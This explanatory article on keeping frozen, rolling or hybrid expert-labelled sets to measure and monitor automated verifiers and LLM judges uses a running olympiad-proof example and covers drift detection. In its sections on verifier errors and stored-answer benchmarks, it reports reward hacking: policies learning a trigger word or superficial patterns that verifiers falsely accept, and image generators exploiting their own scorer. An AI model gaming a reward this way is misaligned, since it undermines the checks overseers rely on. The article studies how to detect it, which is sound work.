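# Fixed versus rolling trusted sets for anchoring automated verifiers

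## What a trusted set checks, and what can be frozen or refreshed

An automated verifier is a program or model that accepts, rejects or scores another model's outputs. Developers use verifiers in training, where the verdicts serve as rewards, and in evaluation, where they add up to the score a team reports. Some verifiers match a final answer against a key, some run a program against unit tests, and some are language models, called judges, that read and assess an answer. All of them make mistakes, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) documents across 58 studies. To learn how often a verifier errs, and on what, a team needs a trusted set, which is a collection of outputs labeled by a better source, usually human experts. A team can keep the same trusted set for a whole project or draw a new one every month, and the choice determines what it can learn about the verifier.

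Suppose a team uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, to teach a language model to write proofs for olympiad-style mathematics problems. The model being trained is called the policy. An answer key can't settle whether a proof holds, so a second language model, the verifier, accepts or rejects each proof, and the policy earns a reward for every acceptance. The team can also pay mathematicians to label about 300 proofs a month.

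Real projects look much like this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematical experts score a sample of machine-written proofs, trained a verifier to reproduce the scores, and then used that verifier as the reward for training a proof-writing model. At Netflix, language models write short explanations of why a title suits a viewer. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, started with roughly 900 human-labelled explanations and added about 300 a week, each of which was read by at least three raters. If the mathematics team wanted the same redundancy, a budget of 300 readings would give it only 100 labelled proofs.

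Using a stronger model instead of human graders to check the verifier may save money but miss the same errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's own verifier scored its six submitted proofs at roughly 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave 30. A separate jury of models, run after the contest, also arrived at about 32 and overrated the same two proofs. Six proofs are very few and two points is a small gap, but the jury repeated the verifier's errors, which only the human graders caught.

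### Counting the verifier's errors

Suppose the mathematicians label 300 of this month's proofs, and the team sets their labels against the verifier's verdicts.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Wrong proofs | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The 30 wrong proofs that the verifier accepted are false positives, and the 18 correct proofs that it rejected are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, here 162/180, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, here 90/120, or 0.75; one minus specificity is the false-positive rate, 0.25. Youden's J combines the two:

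J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65

Youden proposed the index in 1950 as a measure of diagnostic tests, and the medical commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains its scale. A value of 1 means the test never errs, 0 means its results carry no information, and a negative value means its results are misleading.

A simpler summary would be the share of verdicts that match the experts' labels, which is 84% here. But that share depends on how many of the proofs are correct, and it can rise while the verifier gets worse. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta with 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which broke a rule. One judge matched 90% of the labels but caught only 57% of the violations, giving it a J of 0.49. Another matched 85% of the labels but caught 76% of the violations, giving it a higher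 J of 0.61.

Collot and colleagues show that if a verifier has the same error rates for two policies, the difference in their acceptance rates equals the true difference in correctness multiplied by J. With the verifier in the table, a new policy that writes correct proofs 10 percentage points more often would raise the acceptance rate by only 6.5 points. For training, the sign of J matters most. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common training algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. In their equations, the share of wrong outputs shrinks when J is above zero, has no systematic direction at zero, and grows until wrong outputs dominate when J is below zero. Their training runs on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

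J alone is still not enough. It gives both error rates equal weight, though one may do more harm than the other. At J = 0.3, runs by Rad and colleagues ended with an accuracy of 16.0% when false negatives dominated and 14.6% when false positives did, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Their analysis also treats errors as random, but a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a false acceptance. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which "python" was such a trigger, and the share of problems the policy solved on one attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. So the mathematics team should record both rates, and somebody should read each of the 30 false positives to see whether they have something in common.

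The budget limits how precisely the team can measure any of this. The team estimates specificity from only the 120 wrong proofs, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. If the policy improves until only 30 proofs in 300 are wrong, the same budget gives a margin roughly twice as wide.

### Two things that change, and three questions

The policy changes with every training step, and only outputs of its current version are on-policy. Last month's proofs, for instance, are off-policy. Some training pipelines limit how old outputs can be. Moshkov and colleagues, for example, discarded attempts more than four update steps old. Mathematicians can't label a trusted set that quickly, so in practice a trusted set counts as "on-policy" if its proofs came from the policy that was current on the day they were sampled.

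The verifier changes too, though less often and sometimes without notice. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier in each round before retraining the proof writer. Kong and colleagues built a pipeline that rewrites a judge's rubric when the judge's agreement with human raters declines, though nothing triggered a rewrite during their five-week test. A team that uses a provider's model as its judge may get a new version whenever the provider chooses, a situation Li (2026) studies in *Who Drifted*. If scores then fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become harsher, and the scores alone don't show which.

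A team can use a trusted set to check whether the verifier has changed, whether it still works on what the policy now produces, and what its current error rate is.

The cleanest way to test whether a verifier has changed is to run both versions on the same proofs. Li does this with an "anchor set", a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the items and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly advises management scholars who classify texts with language models to keep a frozen audit set and rerun it whenever the model version changes.

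Old proofs are much weaker evidence of whether the verifier still works on new ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, distinguishes rerunning a labelled set after the judge has changed from applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another model's answers. The second is safe only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, and Fiedler found a case where they were not. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On mathematics questions the gap was smaller and may have been chance. Qwen and Gemma are unrelated models, while the team has versions of one policy, so the size of the gap does not carry over to the team's case. But the result does show that J depends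 on the policy as well as the verifier, so a J measured on March's proofs may not hold for June's.

To estimate a judge's current error rate, a team needs a sample that represents current outputs, or one it can reweight to do so. Kong and colleagues oversample newly added titles each week because they expect problems to appear there first. This is a sensible way to detect whether a judge has stopped working, but an unweighted error rate from such a sample would not describe the whole traffic. They make a similar point about their starting set, which they held at about 54% failures although failures are far rarer in what the system generates. According to Gupta and Joshi, almost all published error rates come from fixed collections of outputs. They ask researchers to report both rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

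### The four layers of an item

An item in a trusted set has four layers. In the example, the prompt is the mathematics problem, the response is the proof, the label is the mathematician's verdict, and the labelling guideline is the set of rules behind that verdict. A team can decide for each layer whether to freeze or refresh it. Correcting a label takes one more reading, but a new problem needs a new proof, and a new proof needs a new label. Changing the guideline takes the most work because, strictly speaking, the experts should then go through every item again.

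A team can keep the prompts in a trusted set fixed while refreshing the responses. Collot and colleagues reserve the word "benchmark" for a collection of prompts and call a collection of prompts, responses and labels a "golden set". If the team gives the policy the same 300 problems each month, the new proofs are on-policy even though the problems are old. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests of whether models behave as intended. It calls an evaluation off-policy when the candidate responses come from a fixed corpus and on-policy when the model gets only the prompt and has to respond itself. It argues that results on the fixed responses can differ from the risk in deployment if the model's own responses are distributed differently. However, if the team has since moved training to harder problems, new proofs of the old problems miss part of what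 the verifier now has to judge.

A proof's label can change even if the proof doesn't, as when a second mathematician finds a gap that the first overlooked. Correcting the label makes the set more accurate, but new results can't be compared with earlier ones unless the team rescores the verifier's old verdicts against the new label.

The guideline is the easiest layer to overlook. Shao and colleagues had experts give 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A team that wants an accept or reject label has to decide where the middle grade goes. Suppose the table above counts 0.5 as wrong, 24 of the 120 wrong proofs have that grade, and the verifier accepted 20 of those 24. If the team decides that such proofs should pass, sensitivity becomes 182/204, specificity becomes 86/96, and J rises from 0.65 to 0.79, even though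 the policy, the verifier and the 300 proofs haven't changed.

Guidelines shift in practice, and not only through carelessness. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for one way this happens. People grading model outputs needed criteria in order to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, some of which depended on the particular outputs they saw. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a test for vagueness, which is whether two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on a task. At Netflix, writing experts revise the guidelines when the weekly review turns up a recurring problem. Because the raters follow the same guidelines that seed the judges' rubrics, a revision changes the standard for both. This helps keep them aligned, but it makes it harder to compare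 this month's agreement with last month's.

Scores become even harder to interpret when several layers change together. After the olympiad ended, NVIDIA's system kept searching and found a new proof for Problem 6, where its submitted proof had earned 1 point. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 points out of 7, but they worked without the official marking scheme, and Moshkov and colleagues call the score unofficial. The three extra points may reflect a better proof, a more lenient standard, or both.

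### Frozen, rolling and hybrid sets

A frozen set keeps all four layers fixed, and only the verifier's verdicts are new on each run. For a rolling set, the team draws new responses from the current policy at intervals and has experts label them. The prompts may be old or new, but the guideline should stay the same as long as the team wants to compare draws. A hybrid set keeps some items unchanged at each refresh and replaces the others. The mathematics team might carry over 100 proofs with their labels and add 200 new ones, so experts would label 200 proofs that month instead of 300.

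A frozen set makes J comparable over time but can become less relevant as the policy changes. If J on the same 300 proofs falls between March and June, the verifier has become worse at judging those proofs. But by June the policy may write quite different proofs, with different mistakes, and an unchanged verifier will keep its old J on the March proofs however badly it handles the new ones. A rolling set contains the new proofs, so it can show the new failures, but its composition changes with every draw. If J falls from one draw to the next, the verifier may have changed, the policy may have begun to write proofs that are harder to judge, or the month's problems may have been difficult. Separating a change in the verifier from a change in the policy takes a calculation that uses both kinds of set.

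## Building a frozen set that detects changes in the verifier

The frozen half of that calculation needs a set that the team built in advance. Once scores start to fall, the team can find out how last month's verifier would have scored the same proofs only if it can still run that version, which may not be possible with a hosted model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 language models as graders of student essays. Partway through, the provider cut off access to one of them, Claude Sonnet 4. Sunkavalli found out because every judge rescored a fixed set of 12 essays at intervals, and all 12 requests to that model failed. A silent replacement is harder to notice. According to *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a team can't rule out a hidden change by pinning the model name if the provider returns no fingerprint, an identifier of the system that produced the reply.

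### Preparing the set

In March, for example, the mathematics team builds a frozen set of 100 proofs. It draws them from the policy's current output before monitoring starts, so that nobody can pick items to fit a suspected change. Two mathematicians grade each proof independently and a third settles any disagreements, which fits within one month's budget of 300 readings. The team stores each final label with the guideline the graders used.

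It then keeps the set separate from everything used to build or change the verifier. Shao and colleagues trained their verifier on expert-scored proofs. A verifier trained this way on the frozen items could learn to reproduce their labels without getting better at judging other proofs. Changes to a judge's prompt need the same separation. *PromptOps* (2026), which presents a method for revising judge prompts during deployment, warns that correcting known failures can introduce errors on cases the judge used to handle well. Frozen items are a fair check for such errors only if nobody used them to write the revision.

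Next the team runs the verifier over the whole set and stores the scores as a baseline. Li's experiments replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge reproduces its baseline exactly, but a live judge's scores usually vary between runs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had several judges score research proposals twice with nothing changed, and 24% of Qwen 3.5's top-30% selection changed between the two passes. The team should therefore average several passes, and keep the prompt and sampling settings the same from then on.

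After that, the current verifier rescores the frozen proofs on a fixed schedule. Li inserts one random item from the anchor set at every fifth position in the stream of ordinary outputs, which adds judge calls equal to a fifth of the stream.

The items and labels in a frozen set don't change, so a lasting shift in the results must come from the verifier, which here includes its weights, prompt, settings and serving software. Because the items are fixed, the set can't be used to detect when an unchanged verifier starts to fail on new kinds of output, a problem that *PromptOps* calls "judge drift".

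### Turning rescored items into evidence

Li measures each rescoring by the gap between the judge's score and the human label. With the judge's score y and the label h both on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, a higher value means the judge was more generous, and a lower one means it was harsher. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, a false acceptance scores 1, a correct verdict 0.5 and a false rejection 0. If the 100 frozen proofs have the same proportions as the 300 in the earlier table, the verifier wrongly accepts 10, wrongly rejects 6 and gets 84 right. The baseline q, the average gap over the whole set, is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.52.

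The team now needs a rule for deciding when the gap has moved too far from 0.52 to be chance. Li's rule works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets, at each rescoring, that the gap will fall on one particular side of the baseline. As long as the verifier is unchanged the bets are fair, and no strategy can be expected to make money. A gambler who gets rich anyway is evidence that the verifier has changed. Each bet multiplies the stake by

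e = 1 + λ(g − q) when betting that the verifier has become more lenient,

e = 1 + λ(q − g) when betting that it has become harsher,

and the running total of evidence is the product of all the multipliers so far. The number λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may set it using earlier results but not the one about to arrive, and a cap on λ keeps the stake from going below zero.

With λ = 0.5, a bet on leniency multiplies the stake by 1.24 after a false acceptance, 0.99 after a correct verdict and 0.74 after a false rejection. If the verifier is unchanged, these outcomes have probabilities of 10%, 84% and 6%, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. If an update raises false acceptances to 20% of the set and cuts false rejections to 2%, the stake grows by about 3% per rescoring and typically reaches 20 after about 100 rescorings. Li's procedure sets λ from the gaps it has already recorded,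 so it can bet more as a consistent shift emerges.

The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, the probability that the stake ever reaches b is at most 1/b. Li runs two bets for each of R rubrics, one in each direction, and sounds the alarm when any stake reaches 2R/α, where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 20 for a single accept-or-reject verdict and 100 for five rubrics. Because the bound covers the whole game, the team can check the stakes after every rescoring and stop whenever it likes without raising the probability of a false alarm above α.

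The average gap misses some changes. If false acceptances among the 100 proofs rise from 10 to 13 and false rejections from 6 to 9, the average stays at 0.52, although J falls from 0.65 to about 0.53. The team can detect such changes by running separate bets on the correct proofs and the wrong ones. That doubles the number of bets, so the threshold rises from 20 to 40.

Judges that give graded scores can fail in a way that their average score doesn't reveal. Zhang and Yang compared adjacent versions of three open models on a fixed pool of proposals. The average score rose from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, as it would if the judge had simply become more lenient, but the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its scores no longer separated sound proposals from flawed ones, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal and its lists of defects still showed the difference.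 Gemma's new version was harsher on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones, so no single correction could convert the old scores into the new ones.

Zhang and Yang propose three checks on a frozen set, in order. A team first looks for collapse, meaning that more than half the scores share one value or that clean and flawed items score almost the same. If it finds collapse, it doesn't deploy the new judge. It then checks whether the ranking of items has changed by more than the judge's own variation between passes. If so, it rescores the old results or keeps the old judge. It recalibrates only if the general level of the scores is all that has moved. Zhang and Yang chose their thresholds after seeing some of the data, but then applied them unchanged to two further pairs of hosted models. Both times the rule indicated recalibration, and a closer look at the scores supported this.

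### Was it the policy or the verifier?

An alarm from the frozen set shows that the verifier has changed. It doesn't by itself explain a fall in the scores of ordinary outputs, so Li combines it with a second alarm. A cheap judge scores every output, and the main judge scores a sample. Another series of bets tests whether the main judge's average score on any topic and rubric has fallen more than 0.05 below its earlier level. However, a harsher judge can set off this alarm even if the outputs haven't got worse.

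Li's rule compares the times of the two alarms, using a guard window of W positions in the stream. Li uses "system" to mean the product under evaluation, which is the policy in the mathematics example.

- The verdict is "none" if neither alarm sounds.
- It is "judge" if the frozen-set alarm sounds first, or no more than W positions after the main alarm.
- It is "system" if the main alarm sounds and the frozen-set alarm doesn't follow within W positions.

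When both alarms sound close together, the verdict is "judge", because a judge that has changed can't be trusted to show that the product got worse. This is sensible, but if the policy also deteriorated that week, the team won't learn this from the rule and has to re-establish the judge's baseline before looking again.

If only the system has changed, the probability of a false "judge" verdict is at most α, however wide the window. The probability of the opposite error, attributing a change in the judge to the system, has no fixed limit. This error occurs whenever the main alarm sounds more than W positions before the frozen-set alarm, so its probability depends on how quickly evidence accumulates in each process.

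### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant responses with human ratings on five qualities, and on TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts with ratings on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change took effect at position 300. Li ran the main tests with 60 random seeds per condition. Both alarms had α = 0.1. The main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

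In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. Li calls this a version bump, though it also swaps a larger model for a smaller one. The new judge gave slightly higher scores on average, by no more than 0.072 on the 0–1 scale. Whether Li's method detected the change depended almost entirely on the size of the frozen set and how often the judge rescored it.

| Frozen items | Rescoring | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
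|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th position | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | every 8th position | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | every 5th position | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Even with the largest set, the alarm was slow, with a median delay of 498 positions on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or 100 to 111 rescorings. The system was not blamed in any of these runs, but this was an easy test because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and this judge raised them.

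In the second, harder test, Li kept the same judge model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and up to 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the main alarm with no change in the outputs. Li did 120 runs on each dataset. Only the judge changed in half of them, and the system also got worse in the other half. Using 200 frozen items, rescoring at every fifth position and a window of 300, the rule returned "judge" in all 120 runs on TL;DR and in 110 on HelpSteer2, where it attributed the alarm to the system in the other ten. Li counts "judge" as correct in both halves, so in the 60 runs per dataset where the system also got worse, a "correct" answer disregards a real decline in the product.

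With a window of 50 positions, the rule attributed the change to the system in 29 of the HelpSteer2 runs, compared with 18 at 150 positions. Widening the window didn't change the verdicts in runs where the judge had stayed the same, so the only drawback was a longer wait before the team could conclude that the system was at fault. When nothing had changed, the rule returned "judge" in only 2 of 60 runs on each dataset.

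Li also tried a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps, repeated after every new observation at the 5% level, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and repeating it after every observation makes at least one false alarm much more likely. The Page–Hinkley test, a more careful classical method, kept false alarms under 10% after Li calibrated it on 60 separate unchanged streams. But it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

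In these simulations, Li chose one abrupt change for each stream. They show convincingly that the betting method controls false alarms where the repeated z-test doesn't, which the mathematics also implies. It is less certain how often the betting method would catch the changes providers actually make, because that depends on how large those changes are.

### Why too few rescorings lead to the wrong culprit

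Li found that a small frozen set can lead the rule to attribute changes in the judge to the system, which is worse than missing them. The test used an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores. With 50 frozen items and rescoring at every twentieth position, the rule missed none of the 60 judge changes on HelpSteer2 but attributed 48 of them to the system. On TL;DR, it misattributed 58 of 60. With 200 items and rescoring at every fifth position, misattributions fell to 0 on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR.

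The main alarm sounded first because it received far more of the new, lower scores. The main monitor sent about 30 of every 100 outputs to the changed judge, while the sparse schedule rescored only 5 frozen items over the same 100 outputs. The frozen-set alarm took a median of 420 positions to sound, compared with 120 on the denser schedule, and by then the 50-position window had closed. A team that trusted the verdict would have rolled back a model that had nothing wrong with it.

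A more sensitive monitor for the policy can therefore make attribution worse. Li tested this under the strict prompt, with 30 seeds for each combination of main monitor and rescoring rate. On HelpSteer2, the share of judge changes blamed on the system rose from 3% with the least sensitive main monitor to 33% with the most sensitive, with the frozen-set schedule held constant and a window of 50. A team that monitors the policy more closely should also rescore the frozen set more often or widen the window.

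The comparison between 50 and 200 items changes both the number of items and the rate of rescoring. In the 30-seed experiment Li kept 200 items throughout, which shows the effect of the rate alone. The median delay on HelpSteer2 was 830 positions when the judge rescored at every twentieth position, 695 at every tenth and 430 at every fifth. Much of the improvement therefore comes from rescoring more often, which takes computing time but no expert labour. The mathematics team can rescore its 100 proofs as often as it can afford the calls. This measures the change on those proofs more precisely, but it can't reveal a change that affects only proofs of other kinds.

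### How many items, and which ones

If the team knows when a new version arrives, it can run both versions on the whole frozen set and compare the results item by item, instead of monitoring the verifier continuously. Sunkavalli examined five such replacements on essays marked out of 1,000, where the average score moved by between 19 and 133 points. By resampling the data, Sunkavalli estimated that 20 essays would be enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, needed about 100. This comparison doesn't use human labels, though the team needs them to find out whether the new version is better or worse.

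Comparing verdicts item by item makes such small sets workable. With 40 wrong proofs in the frozen set, the 95% margin on specificity is about 13 points either way, so comparing overall specificity would probably miss a moderate change. But an updated verifier might accept eight wrong proofs that the old one rejected, with no verdicts on wrong proofs flipping the other way. If flips in both directions were equally likely, all eight would go the same way only once in 128 times.

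The set's composition matters as much as its size. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. For judges that still worked, subsets of 16 to 24 proposals drawn in the same proportions gave the same diagnosis as the full set at least 94% of the time. When they ignored the proportions and drew eight at random, 62% of the draws didn't allow the comparison between clean and flawed items. The mathematics team should likewise fix the number of correct and wrong proofs in advance, and include some with the middle grade, where a change in strictness is likely to appear first. It may also want several proofs from each branch of mathematics. Li pools the anchors across topics, and accepts that a change in the judge on only one topic will take longer to detect.

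A set chosen this way is good for detecting a change but can misstate its size. The new Gemma judge was harsher by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's 48 proposals but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, and the 0.11 may have been chance. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the small set understated the change, showing 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool.

Some studies recommend set sizes for a different purpose, converting a judge's scores to a human scale. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) compared randomly drawn sets with sets optimized by searching through 1,000 candidates. They measured the distance between the distributions of corrected scores and human scores on other conversations. With the method that worked best for larger sets, optimizing cut this distance from 0.70 to 0.54 with 8 items and from 0.48 to 0.41 with 32.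 With 128 items, both kinds of set scored 0.42. They settled on 32 optimized items. Their search used more than 1,600 conversations that already had human ratings, so optimizing this way reduces the number of judge calls but not the number of labels needed. It would do little for a team whose main expense is paying mathematicians for labels.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, give a reason to be wary of small sets for this purpose. They rescaled the scores of two LLM judges of health advice in Indian languages to match human ratings. With fewer than about 40 rated items, the rescaled scores were so unstable that the 95% interval for their correlation with other human ratings included zero. For one judge, the correlation was 0.136 without rescaling and 0.112 after rescaling on 40 items, and rescaling helped only with 160 items. The other judge did best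 without rescaling.

Sunkavalli's results look more encouraging. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 after calibration on 10 essays and to 160 after calibration on 100. But Sunkavalli subtracted only a single constant from each judge's scores, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a separate slope and offset for every rubric. The two studies also use different measures, and subtracting a constant can reduce an error in points without changing a correlation. A set of 20 to 50 items may be enough to detect a large shift in a verifier, or even to remove it on average, but it is too small for a detailed correction. For subtle shifts, the evidence from Li and Sunkavalli suggests using 100 items or more.

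### When the labels stop being the standard

This assumes that the frozen labels remain a valid standard, a limit that Li states. A label that was wrong from the start distorts J but does little harm to the alarm, because the same error affects the baseline and every later rescoring. A change in the standard is more serious. Suppose that in June the team decides to pass proofs with minor omissions and rewrites the verifier's prompt to match. The new verifier accepts frozen proofs that the March labels count as wrong, so the gap rises and the alarm sounds. The verifier has changed, but the apparent loss of accuracy may be an improvement under the new rules.

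In the reverse case, the mathematicians change their standard but nobody updates the verifier. This raises no alarm, because the verifier still agrees with the old labels. Li proposes periodically relabeling the anchors against the current standard and recording a new baseline. To find out when relabeling is due, the team can ask a mathematician to regrade a few frozen proofs under the current guideline without seeing the original labels.

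## Recognizing when a frozen set no longer describes the current policy

Relabeling keeps the standard up to date, but the proofs in the frozen set are still the ones the policy wrote in March. An unchanged, deterministic verifier will give them the same verdicts every month, so a constant J is no evidence that it can judge June's proofs.

Suppose the 120 wrong proofs in the earlier table were of two kinds. Ninety contained a computational slip, which the verifier catches 90% of the time, and 30 skipped a necessary step, which it catches only 30% of the time. It rejected 81 + 9 = 90 of them, which gives the specificity of 0.75. By June the policy still gets 120 of 300 proofs wrong, but training has rewarded the errors that the verifier usually misses, so only 30 proofs contain a slip and 90 skip a step. The verifier now rejects 27 + 27 = 54 of them. Specificity has fallen to 0.45, and since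 sensitivity is still 0.90, J has fallen to 0.35. J on the frozen set is still 0.65, because the verifier catches each kind of error at the same rate as before and the mix of errors in that set hasn't changed.

### A constant score and a failing judge

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) reports the same thing in image generators trained on their own scores. These generators can also interpret pictures, so one model can make an image and then score how well it fits the prompt. Chen and Pan used that score as the reward. In one version of the experiment, they froze the weights that produced the score, so training could change the policy but not the verifier.

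A fixed probe built before training began contained 300 prompts, each with one stored image that satisfied the prompt and one that violated it. The frozen verifier's AUC on this probe is the probability that it scores the good image above the bad one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.812 at every checkpoint, because neither the verifier nor the probe changed. Meanwhile, the verifier's rank correlation with an external panel's judgments of the policy's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

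The panel was three models that predict human preferences, so the experiment shows a loss of agreement with other models, not with experts. A rank correlation can also fall just because the images have become more alike in quality. But the policy's results on two separate prompt-following benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, fell by 7.6 and 3.0 points while the score it assigned to its own images rose, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to the choice of panel or measure.

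The fixed probe did detect a change in the verifier, which is its purpose, but it missed the change in the policy. When the verifier shared weights with the policy and so changed during training, the verifier's AUC on the same 300 prompts fell to between 0.610 and 0.669 in all five runs.

Looking for strange outputs would not have helped much either. With the frozen verifier, the policy's images remained varied, and their measured likelihood stayed within the range that covered 95% of the original model's images. The images were coherent but got details of the prompt wrong, such as showing a van instead of a white truck.

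Chen and Pan also trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps, refreshing the verifier between rounds on the policy's current images, with labels from the verifier itself. Agreement recovered after each refresh but declined again within every round, and its peaks fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. The images were on-policy, but the labels contained no independent evidence about where the verifier was wrong.

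A small amount of outside evidence made a large difference. In a related pair of runs, the policy's GenEval score fell from 0.495 to 0.449 after it trained on its own judgments alone, but reached 0.544 when the external panel scored one in 16 of the training images.

### Better on stored answers, worse in training

A verifier can score better on a static labelled set and still become a worse reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. They collected 8,000 responses and had GPT-4o label them. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

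They then fine-tuned a small language model as a verifier and tested it on stored answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. On this test, fine-tuning raised its sensitivity from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, from 0.68 to 0.73.

During training, Huang and colleagues first ran each answer through the rule-based checker, then passed only the rejected answers to the model-based verifier. At each checkpoint, they sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and compared the reward with GPT-4o's assessment. With the fine-tuned verifier, the two stayed close until about iteration 450. Then the reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's assessment later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce superficial patterns with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted. The stored answers gave little warning of this weakness because they came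 from models that had never trained against this verifier.

The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when the rule-based checker was the only reward. Using the same small model without fine-tuning raised the average to 57.3, even though that model had done worse on the stored answers.

Rule-based checkers, by contrast, almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected correct ones written in unexpected forms, and did so more often for stronger models. One widely used checker had an average sensitivity of 0.92 on the study's long-reasoning models, lower than on weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. If the same happens within a training run, sensitivity measured on early answers will overstate sensitivity on later ones. But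 the study compared different models, so it doesn't show how fast sensitivity would fall as one policy improves.

Stronger models can also write wrong answers that are harder to reject. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger. That verifier, like the one the mathematics team uses for proofs, had no reference answers. At a specificity of 0.17, J can't exceed 0.17 even if the verifier accepts every correct answer. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A frozen set made up mostly of easy problems would therefore overstate the verifier's sensitivity for a policy that has moved on to hard ones.

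Both the policy's strength and its relationship to the verifier matter. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fixed benchmark of 1,865 prompts for testing reward models, which are verifiers that score each response numerically. It also compared the benchmark results with the models' performance in two uses.

Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicted reward models' performance at two tasks. The first was picking the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark predicted performance well, with a correlation of 0.87. The second was training a policy, Tulu 3 8B, with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Across 17 reward models, the benchmark was much less informative. It could identify the weak ones, but the decent ones that suited the policy all gave similar results, even though their scores ranged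 from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the top scorers often failed to improve the policy because they came from a different lineage, meaning they were built from a different starting model. Even a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct counted as a mismatch, although Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy on a benchmark is not enough. Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks outputs correctly, but the speed of training also depends on reward variance, which is how far apart the model scores the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound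 is ten times higher. Training can therefore be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every output correctly, if it gives them nearly equal scores. Because the variance depends on the policy, the same reward model may work well for one policy and badly for another.

### Reusing old error rates

Even if J has become less certain, the team may want to use the March labels to correct the verifier's June acceptance rate. The standard way to do this comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of correct proofs and p the share that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts some correct proofs and some wrong ones, so

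p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = θJ + 1 − specificity

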